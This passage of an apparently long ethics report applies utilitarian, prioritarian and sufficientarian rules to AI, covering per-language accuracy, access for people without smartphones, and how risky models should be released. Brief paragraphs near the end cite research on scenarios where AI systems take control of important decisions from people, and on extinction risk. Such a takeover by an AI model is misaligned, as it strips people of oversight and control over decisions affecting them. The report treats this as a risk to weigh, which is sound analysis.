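where *u*(*x*) is the benefit to person *x* and *w*(*x*) is a weight that the designer chooses. Average accuracy is the special case in which a correct answer is worth 1 to everyone, a wrong answer is worth 0, and everyone has the same weight. Choosing the model with the best average is therefore an ethical decision, even if the developer thinks of it as a technical one. It also assumes that a correct answer is worth as much to someone checking a film's release date as to someone checking the dose of a medicine.

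Suppose 80% of a product's users speak one language and 20% speak another, and the company could replace its current model with Peak, Lift or Flat. The scores are percentages of correct answers and are again invented.

| Model | Majority language | Minority language | Average per user | Average per language | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90 | 60 | 84 | 75 | 60 |
| Peak | 94 | 58 | 86.8 | 76 | 58 |
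| Lift | 90 | 70 | 86 | 80 | 70 |
| Flat | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Peak has the highest average per user, although it serves the minority worse than the current model. If a developer published only this average, it would report an improvement, and people outside the company could not see which users were worse off. If the company can run both models, it should at least keep the current one for the minority language. That would raise the average to 87.2 and leave neither group worse off.

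Many developers test a model in several languages and average the results, weighting each language equally. Here that method favours Lift, because it gives each minority speaker four times the weight of each majority speaker. But this weight depends on how few people speak a language, not on how badly off they are. The same method would give each speaker of Icelandic far more weight than each speaker of Hausa, although Icelanders are much richer on average.

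A worst-group score judges a model only by the group it serves worst. It applies the maximin rule to test results and shares that rule's weakness of ranking Lift and Flat equally, although Lift is better for the majority and no worse for anyone. The score is also sensitive to chance. If a model's true score were 80% in each of 100 languages and the developer asked 100 questions in each, the lowest measured score would typically be about 70%. The developer might then spend its budget on that language, even though the model handles it as well as the others.

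A developer that looked only at the gap between the languages would choose Flat, which would be the levelling down that Parfit objected to. Machine learning researchers often add fairness constraints that force a system to treat groups more equally, and Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identified cases in which such constraints made certain subgroups significantly worse off. A developer should check every group's score against the previous model before accepting a smaller gap as progress.

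Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, proposed a measure that avoids levelling down. They imagine a cautious version of Harsanyi's observer. Their measure is

*U* = the average of *b*ᵢ^α over everyone,

where *b*ᵢ is person *i*'s benefit and α is between 0 and 1. This ranks systems as the Atkinson formula does with a priority parameter of 1 − α, so α = ½ gives the square-root rule. The designer sets a minimum for *U*, and the computer finds the most accurate system that meets it. In tests, raising this minimum lowered accuracy but also reduced the differences between social groups in how often the system made each kind of error.

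In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one system gives five people benefits of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A worst-group score favours the equal system because its worst-off person does slightly better. The measure they propose favours the unequal system because four people gain a lot and one loses very little. A prioritarian would also favour the unequal system unless their priority parameter were above about 65.

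However, *b*ᵢ measures how well the system treats someone, not how well that person's life is going. In salary prediction, it could be the predicted salary minus the salary the person deserves, plus 1. A rich person whose salary the system underestimates would then get priority over a poor person whose salary it predicts correctly. To apply prioritarianism as philosophers understand it, a developer would also need to know how well off each person is to begin with, as in the comparison of Upgrade and Languages.

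Scores on written tests can also overstate how well a product works for people who speak to it. A voice assistant has to recognise the words, find an answer and say it clearly. If these steps succeed 80%, 90% and 95% of the time, the user gets a correct and understandable answer only about 68% of the time. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) reports that good speech technology exists in only a few languages. It describes a phone service in Zambia that worked only in English, which is the official language but the first language of about 2% of the population.

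Some companies are trying to close this gap. KrosAI runs a phone-based assistant in Nigeria. TechCabal's *KrosAI is building for Africans without smartphones* reports that its voice tools worked best for English spoken with Nigerian, Ghanaian, Kenyan or South African accents, and that the company was working on more local languages. In January 2026 the mobile industry body GSMA funded a project to shrink language models until they run offline on cheap smartphones in Moroccan Arabic and Berber, according to GSMA's *ToumAI*. A developer can measure progress by testing the whole service with native speakers on their own phones and publishing the results for each language.

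### What would count as enough access?

Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments consider "universal basic agency", under which every citizen would be entitled to use good enough AI agents. They compare agents to what Rawls called primary goods, which are useful to people whatever they want from life. The proposal is sufficientarian because some people could have more or better agents as long as everyone had enough. They do not specify how good an agent has to be.

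The capability approach suggests a way to set the minimum standard. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, argue for judging AI by whether people can reach threshold levels of central capabilities. The standard would then describe what a person can do with AI, not the product she receives. For example, it might require that a woman who can't read be able to use her own phone, in a language she speaks well, to find out which public benefits she qualifies for and apply for them.

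To meet that standard, a provider would need to offer a voice service, reliable answers in her language, enough free use to finish the application, and a connection to the government's own systems. A free, text-based chatbot might meet none of these conditions. The standard should also protect her from sudden withdrawal of the service. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with few alternatives may depend most on agents, and so suffer most when one fails.

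A fixed standard may not stay adequate for long. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to negotiate and bid against each other on their users' behalf. If a landlord's agent bargains with a tenant's agent, a tool that was good enough last year may lose to a newer one. How good the tenant's agent needs to be then depends on how good the landlord's is. A sufficientarian who doesn't care about inequality as such would still have to limit inequality here, or keep raising the minimum. A fixed standard works much better for tasks without an opponent, such as explaining a prescription.

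*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that access to AI should become a legal right. It contends that companies trained AI on knowledge the public produced, so they should not restrict its output to people who can pay. It compares AI to a public library. It also notes that the EU's AI Act puts duties on AI providers but gives nobody a right to use their systems.

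Like the tree of knowledge argument, the argument from public knowledge doesn't show that people should benefit through access rather than in some other way. The library comparison also doesn't settle how much access each person should get, because a library lends everyone the same books, while an AI provider can give one person a thousand times as much computing power as another.

Crowcroft and colleagues also predict that shortages of energy and network capacity will lead companies to restrict access. Their example assumes that 1.47 billion people's phones each make 60 AI requests a second at peak times, which seems far too many. So far, basic access has become cheaper. Google cut its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). But companies can withdraw low prices meant to attract customers,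 and a legal right would protect people if they did.

Governments could supply a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make switching hard. A subsidy that people can spend with any provider avoids these problems, but only if some provider supports their language.

### People without electricity, a connection or skills

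Critics may object that access to AI does little for people who lack more basic things. Viamo, a company that provides information by phone, estimates in *Voice AI at population scale* that 2.8 billion people face barriers to using AI because most products require a smartphone, reliable internet and digital confidence. Even a smartphone may not be enough. According to ICTworks, many farmers keep mobile data switched off to save money, and some struggle to read text messages because of poor eyesight.

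Viamo's service in Zambia partly addresses this problem by letting callers with a basic phone and no internet ask ChatGPT questions aloud and hear the replies. Deshpande reports that about 36,000 people asked roughly 614,000 questions between May 2023 and January 2025, and 95% of the questions got a response. Women made up 59% of the users. Callers asked most often about health and education, and some said they could raise subjects they would not discuss with people they knew.

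Viamo chose experienced users of its older information line for the pilot, but many at first didn't understand what the new service could do and sent "empty" questions. They asked more once Viamo played examples, which suggests that some gaps in skill are easy to close.

The pilot does not show that the service improved anyone's life. The figures measure how many questions people asked, not whether their health or harvests improved, and a response may be wrong. Viamo's pilot users went from an average of 5 calls each to 25 after the launch, but there was no comparison group. They were also unusually keen callers who preferred English, so they may have been better off than most Zambians without internet access. Deshpande recommends comparing people who use the service with people who don't.

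In the invented choice between Upgrade and Languages, suppose only half of the 20 million speakers with smartphones could afford the data and knew how to use the model. The gains from Languages would halve, and if the interpreters' losses halved too, a prioritarian would choose Languages only with a parameter above about 1.6, rather than 0.65. Barriers to use therefore weaken the case for Languages under every rule that counts the size of the gains.

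They may also strengthen the case for another plan. Suppose the same budget could pay for a phone service that gave 5 million of the speakers without smartphones 0.2 units each. The total gain would be only 1 million units, so a utilitarian would rank this plan last. It ranks above Languages once the priority parameter reaches just under 2. With the sufficiency line at 30, it is the only one of the three plans that reduces the total shortfall.

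The company should also compare its plan with giving people money. If serving a customer who lives on $1,000 a year costs $1 a month, the company could instead give her $12 a year, more than 1% of her income. That money may do more good than a year of AI if she has no electricity and can put it towards a solar charger. If she already has a charged phone and lives hours from the nearest clinic, a reliable voice service in her own language could easily be worth more.

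## Applying the three rules to the release of risky models

A company choosing between two ordinary products can usually estimate what each will do. A developer knows much less about the effects of a model that could help criminals break into computers or act against its users' interests. It has to compare the sets of outcomes that each choice might lead to, and people who agree on how to rank outcomes can still disagree on how to rank risks.

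### One gamble, different verdicts

Suppose that withholding a model leaves everyone at a well-being level of 66. Releasing it leaves everyone at either 100 or 36, with equal probability. Everyone's expected level under release is 68, so a utilitarian would release the model.

A prioritarian has to decide whether the extra weight applies to people's prospects or to how their lives turn out. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, sets out both methods:

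*ex ante* score = the sum over people of *g*(expected level),

*ex post* score = the expected value of the sum over people of *g*(level),

where *g* is the prioritarian function, such as the square root. He also describes a third method. For each possible outcome, the evaluator finds the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages these "equally distributed equivalents" across outcomes.

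| Method | Withhold | Release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: expected level | 66 | 68 | Release |
| Square roots, *ex ante* | 8.12 | 8.25 | Release |
| Square roots, *ex post* | 8.12 | 8.00 | Withhold |
| Square roots, equally distributed equivalent | 66 | 68 | Release |
| Expected shortfall from a line at 42 | 0 | 3 | Withhold |

The *ex post* score for release is the average of √36 and √100, which is 8. A guaranteed well-being level of 64 would score the same, so an *ex post* prioritarian who uses square roots gives up two units of expected well-being to avoid the gamble. If the priority parameter is below about 0.25, the same method favours release.

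Sufficientarians face the same choice of method. One who looks only at expected levels does not object to release, since the expected level of 68 is far above the line of 42. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) develops the alternative, which gives absolute priority to shortfalls in any possible outcome. Even if the chance of 36 were one in a billion, this rule would require withholding the model, because withholding leaves nobody below the line.

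They also prove that such a rule must sometimes choose what gives everyone worse prospects, even when everybody shares exactly the same risk. The proof needs only three options:

1. Giving everyone 42 for certain is better than giving everyone an even chance of 36 or 42, because everyone's prospects are better.
2. Replace the 42 in that gamble with 100. The change affects only well-being above the line, so under absolute priority it can't make up for the risk of 36. The certain 42 is still better.
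3. But the new gamble gives everyone an expected level of 68, so everyone's prospects are better than with a certain 42.

Anyone who gives shortfalls absolute priority must therefore accept step 2 and reject the principle behind steps 1 and 3.

### Is it wrong to override everyone's prospects?

*Ex post* prioritarians also reject that principle, *ex ante* Pareto, which is a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that rejecting it ignores the difference between a risk to one person and a conflict between two people. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, restates their objection with a stranger, Tom, who is equally likely to be at a well-being level of 10 or 80. We can either raise him to 20 if he is at 10 or raise him to 91 if he is at 80. The second option gives him the larger expected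 gain, 5.5 units against 5, but a prioritarian chooses the first.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it is reasonable to choose the second, at least if we set aside how Tom compares with other people. If he turns out to be at 10, we can tell him we took a good bet on his behalf. We couldn't say this if we knew Tom was at 10 and someone else, Ted, was at 80, because helping Ted would give Tom no chance of benefiting. Tom's claim should then get extra weight.

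Parfit first replies by combining the two cases. Suppose one man is at 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which is which. According to Parfit, Otsuka would help whoever is at 10. But Tom's prospects are the same as when he was alone, so if he has a complaint here despite the good bet, it is hard to see why he didn't have one before. Otsuka could answer that in this case somebody is certain to be badly off. Parfit thinks certainty can't matter in this way. If saving ten lives is better than saving five, a one-in-two chance of saving ten is also better than the same chance of saving five.

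His second reply fits AI more closely. When we decide for people without knowing what they would prefer, many of us think we should be more cautious than they might be for themselves. If Tom could tell us that he wanted the gamble, a prioritarian could respect his choice. A developer that releases a model worldwide is gambling for billions of people it hasn't asked. But a person could accept this reason for caution with other people's lives without believing that benefits to the worse off matter more.

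The way we measure well-being also affects how far withholding the model goes against people's own interests. If the units come from gambles, a gamble with a higher expected level is by definition better for the person, so withholding the model denies everyone a bet that is in their own interest. The other kind of scale McCarthy describes uses direct judgements about the size of gains. On that scale, people thinking only of themselves might also turn down an even chance of 36 or 100.

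### Shared risks and hidden victims

Adler defends the *ex post* method by showing that the *ex ante* method can choose a policy certain to turn out worse by its own standard. Suppose one policy puts Lillian and Maya at 49 each. Another puts one at 70 and the other at 30, with each woman equally likely to get the 70. Under the square-root rule, 49 and 49 score 14, while 70 and 30 score 13.84, whoever gets the 70. Each woman's expected level under the second policy is 50, so the *ex ante* method chooses it. But an adviser who knew how things would turn out would always recommend the first.

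Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) make a similar argument in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* about two children who are going blind. One medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight. The second saves one child's sight completely and leaves the other child's severely impaired, but nobody knows which child will do well. Each child has better prospects with the second medicine. They argue that someone who cares about the worse off should still choose the first, because that person would choose it if they knew which child would do well with the second.

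Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that their argument doesn't cover cases in which everyone does well or badly together. In the gamble between 36 and 100, a fully informed adviser would recommend release if the outcome were 100 and withholding if it were 36. The third method was designed for such shared risks and treats them as a utilitarian would.

Adler objects that, under that method, people whom a decision doesn't affect can change the verdict. Suppose there is also an unaffected group, as large as the group facing the gamble. With square roots, the third method favours release if the unaffected group's welfare is below about 65 and opposes it above that level. An evaluator might even need to know how well off past generations were. The *ex post* method avoids this problem, but it requires rejecting *ex ante* Pareto, which Adler admits is probably a minority view among specialists. The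 case for *ex post* priority seems strong when some people will lose so that others can gain, but it is weaker when everyone shares one risk, and then it depends more on Parfit's appeal to caution.

Most misuse is closer to the children's case, because it harms some people and spares others. Suppose ten million people are at 60. A new model would raise nearly all of them by 0.06, but it would also help criminals ruin one person in a thousand, leaving each victim at 10. Nobody knows who the victims will be, so everyone's expected level rises by about 0.01.

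The developer can nevertheless be almost sure that there will be about 10,000 victims. The total gain is about 600,000 units and the total loss is 500,000, so a utilitarian releases the model, as does an *ex ante* prioritarian. An *ex post* prioritarian who uses square roots withholds it unless each of the others gains more than about 0.07 units. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection gives little support to release here, because the victims and the people who gain are different people.

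Release is even harder to justify to people who never use the model. If they face the same one-in-a-thousand risk and gain nothing, their expected level falls by 0.05, so *ex ante* Pareto no longer favours release. Parfit describes a similar case with two patients, Jack and Jill. The safe treatment lets both live to 70. The risky one gives an even chance that Jill lives to 90 instead of 70, and an equal chance that Jack dies at 60 instead of 70. Parfit thinks a prioritarian can reject the risky treatment even if they would let Jack take the same gamble for his own benefit, because the treatment lowers Jack's life expectancy to 65 and raises Jill's to 80. On this version of prioritarianism, people's prospects matter as well as how their lives turn out.

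### Who gains and who is exposed

A developer has more options than releasing a model to everyone or to no one.

| Form of release | Who gains most directly | Who is exposed | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | People who can run or adapt the model, and their customers | Anyone whom a malicious user can reach | No |
| Staged release | Early users first, then the public | Fewer people at first, more at each stage | Yes, unless a later stage opens the weights |
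| Vetted access | Approved organisations and the people they serve | Anyone harmed if an approved user misuses, loses or resells access | Largely, by closing accounts |
| Internal use only | The company, and whoever benefits from its discoveries | Anyone harmed by theft of the model or by its own actions | Yes, if staff notice a problem in time |

If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a clinic or university can keep using the model even if the company fails or a government cuts off foreigners, as the US government did in June 2026. The drawback is that criminals can also keep using it.

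Staged release is valuable because the developer may learn which outcome it faces. In the gamble between 36 and 100, suppose a small, harmless trial would always reveal a dangerous model, and the developer would then withhold it. Everyone would end up at 100 or 66, and under every rule that is better than withholding the model at once. An *ex post* prioritarian using square roots would prefer the trial to withholding even if it caught a dangerous model only about 12% of the time, while a sufficientarian who gives absolute priority to shortfalls would insist on 100%. But some harms appear only after millions of people have a model, so a trial with a few careful customers may miss them.

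Anthropic combines general release with vetting by offering Fable 5.2 to everyone with safeguards and Mythos 5.2 only by application. If a security company uses Mythos to fix a flaw in common software, the fix benefits people who have never heard of Anthropic, but not those whose old phones no longer receive updates.

Followers of all three rules can support this arrangement and still disagree about who should get Mythos first. A utilitarian would start with the defenders who can prevent the most harm, perhaps those who protect large cloud services. A prioritarian would give more weight to systems that badly off people depend on, such as public hospitals and aid payments. Vetting may make it harder for the defenders of these systems to get access, because a small clinic's only technician is less likely to qualify than a large company's security team. American companies and federal agencies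 were also the first to regain access after the June order. Anthropic could reduce this bias by accepting applications from groups that protect many small organisations.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but also denies them its benefits. This restriction may do little about risks that arise as soon as the model exists. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, examine scenarios in which future AI systems take control of important decisions from people. This could happen without public access, since a company could hand over its own decisions to a model to save money or keep up with competitors. Outsiders would be exposed to the consequences and have little chance to detect the danger.

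### Do open models serve the worst off best?

Supporters of open release argue that it does most for people whom companies neglect. A local group can adapt an open model to a language that its developer ignored, and nobody has to pay the developer for each question. But users still need hardware to run the model, and the processors for Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, that data, computing power and expertise are often concentrated far from the people who most need them. No AI system has yet gained formal recognition under the existing standard for digital public goods.

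Poor people therefore benefit from open models mainly through the organisations that adapt the models, and closed models can reach poor people in the same way. Viamo's phone service in Zambia uses ChatGPT, so open weights are not necessary to reach people without internet access, but this example doesn't show which kind of model reaches more of them or helps them more. To find out, researchers would have to compare services built on open and closed models by cost, accuracy, language and their users' initial well-being. They should also count interruptions, since a service built on a closed model stops if the supplier withdraws the model.

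The best choice may also depend on the model. A small open model that answers farmers' questions offline could provide much of the benefit with little of the risk. An open version of the most capable cybersecurity model would help attackers more, and few poor communities could afford to run it.

### Are the worst off least able to absorb harm?

Supporters of restriction, by contrast, argue that poor people suffer most when something goes wrong, because they have few savings and weak public services. This seems right for equal losses of money. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, losing $200 harms someone on $1,000 a year about 56 times as much as someone on $50,000.

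The poor may not suffer most of the harm from misuse, because criminals have more to steal from richer people, who also keep more of their money and records online. Someone on $50,000 would have the larger expected loss of well-being if they were more than 56 times as likely as the poorer person to lose $200. Very poor people may have no online account to lose, but a ransomware attack can still close the only hospital near them.

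Reports in November 2026 described a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but a rise in attacks shows little about how the harm is distributed. To test the claim about the worse off, researchers would need to know who lost money, medical care or a job as a result, and how well off those people were beforehand. They would also have to look beyond official statistics, since many countries may not count such attacks.

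Organisations with little money or expertise are probably easier to attack, which is a reason to take the claim seriously. But some poorly protected organisations are in rich countries, and the people who depend on them may be fairly well off.

Both claims about the worse off could be true of the same model. If its benefits and harms fell mainly on people at similar levels of welfare, a prioritarian would give extra weight to both, and the verdict would depend mostly on how large the benefits and harms were. The extra weight matters more when they fall on groups at different levels, for example if programmers in rich countries gain from an open model while patients in underfunded hospitals bear the risk.

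### A small chance of catastrophe

The possibility of human extinction can dominate a decision even if the worse off get no extra weight. Growiec and Prettner compare futures in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. They find that someone maximising human welfare would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even if it were already low, and might choose not to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The possible abundance could outweigh the risk only if well-being from consumption can rise without limit, and even then safety would be worth paying a lot for. These results cover AI takeover but not accidents or deliberate misuse. They also concern systems far more powerful than those in an ordinary product update, and the probabilities are very uncertain.

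The three launches from the start of the report show how the choice of rule still matters. Suppose each launch also carries some chance of a catastrophe that would leave everyone at a level of 1. The table gives the highest chance of catastrophe at which each launch is still better than no launch, using *ex post* scores for the prioritarian rules.

| Rule | Premium | Broad | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
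| Utilitarian sum | 10.6% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Square roots | 5.4% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Logarithms | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Total shortfall, line at 42 | 2.2% | 6.3% | 7.3% |

Prioritarians and sufficientarians can be more or less cautious than utilitarians, depending on the model. They accept less risk than utilitarians for Premium, which mostly helps people who are already well off, but the sufficientarian and the square-root prioritarian accept more risk for Basic. The sufficientarian doesn't veto every launch, because some people are already below the line and withholding the model leaves them there.

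These percentages are so high only because the invented launches improve people's lives far more than most products do. If every gain were a thousandth as large, the limits would range from about 1 in 8,500 to 1 in 46,000. Every rule in the table would then forbid all three launches at a 1-in-5,000 chance of catastrophe and allow them all at 1 in 50,000. The choice of rule would matter only for risks between those limits. A developer whose estimate of the danger could be wrong by a factor of a hundred would usually learn more from studying the danger than from refining its welfare function.

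Even with these smaller gains, a prioritarian who applied square roots to people's prospects would accept about 1.7 times as high a chance of catastrophe as one who applied them to outcomes. The zero point also matters because, with a priority parameter of 1 or more, the Atkinson score falls without limit as anyone's level approaches zero. Any chance of a life at exactly zero would then rule out a launch, unless withholding the model carried such a chance as well. An evaluator should check whether ruling out a launch for this reason reflects a moral judgement or only the formula.

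Counting future generations can change the limits much more. Suppose a launch raises everyone alive from 66 to 68 unless it causes a catastrophe that leaves them at 1. A utilitarian who counts only these people accepts a risk of catastrophe of up to about 3%. If the catastrophe would also prevent a thousand times as many future lives at 66, and the utilitarian counts those lives in the total, the limit falls to about 1 in 33,000. If the launch would also raise all those future people to 68, the limit returns to about 3%. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether the benefits would last as long as the harm.

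When a release is delayed, people usually lose only the benefits they would have had in the meantime. If the gain from 66 to 68 built up evenly over 50 years, each person would lose 0.04 units by waiting a year for more safety tests. Counting only people alive now, a utilitarian should wait if the tests would cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.06 percentage points, and an *ex post* prioritarian using square roots should wait if they would cut it by at least about 0.03 points. But some people would lose far more than others, since a patient who dies during that year loses everything the model could have done for them.
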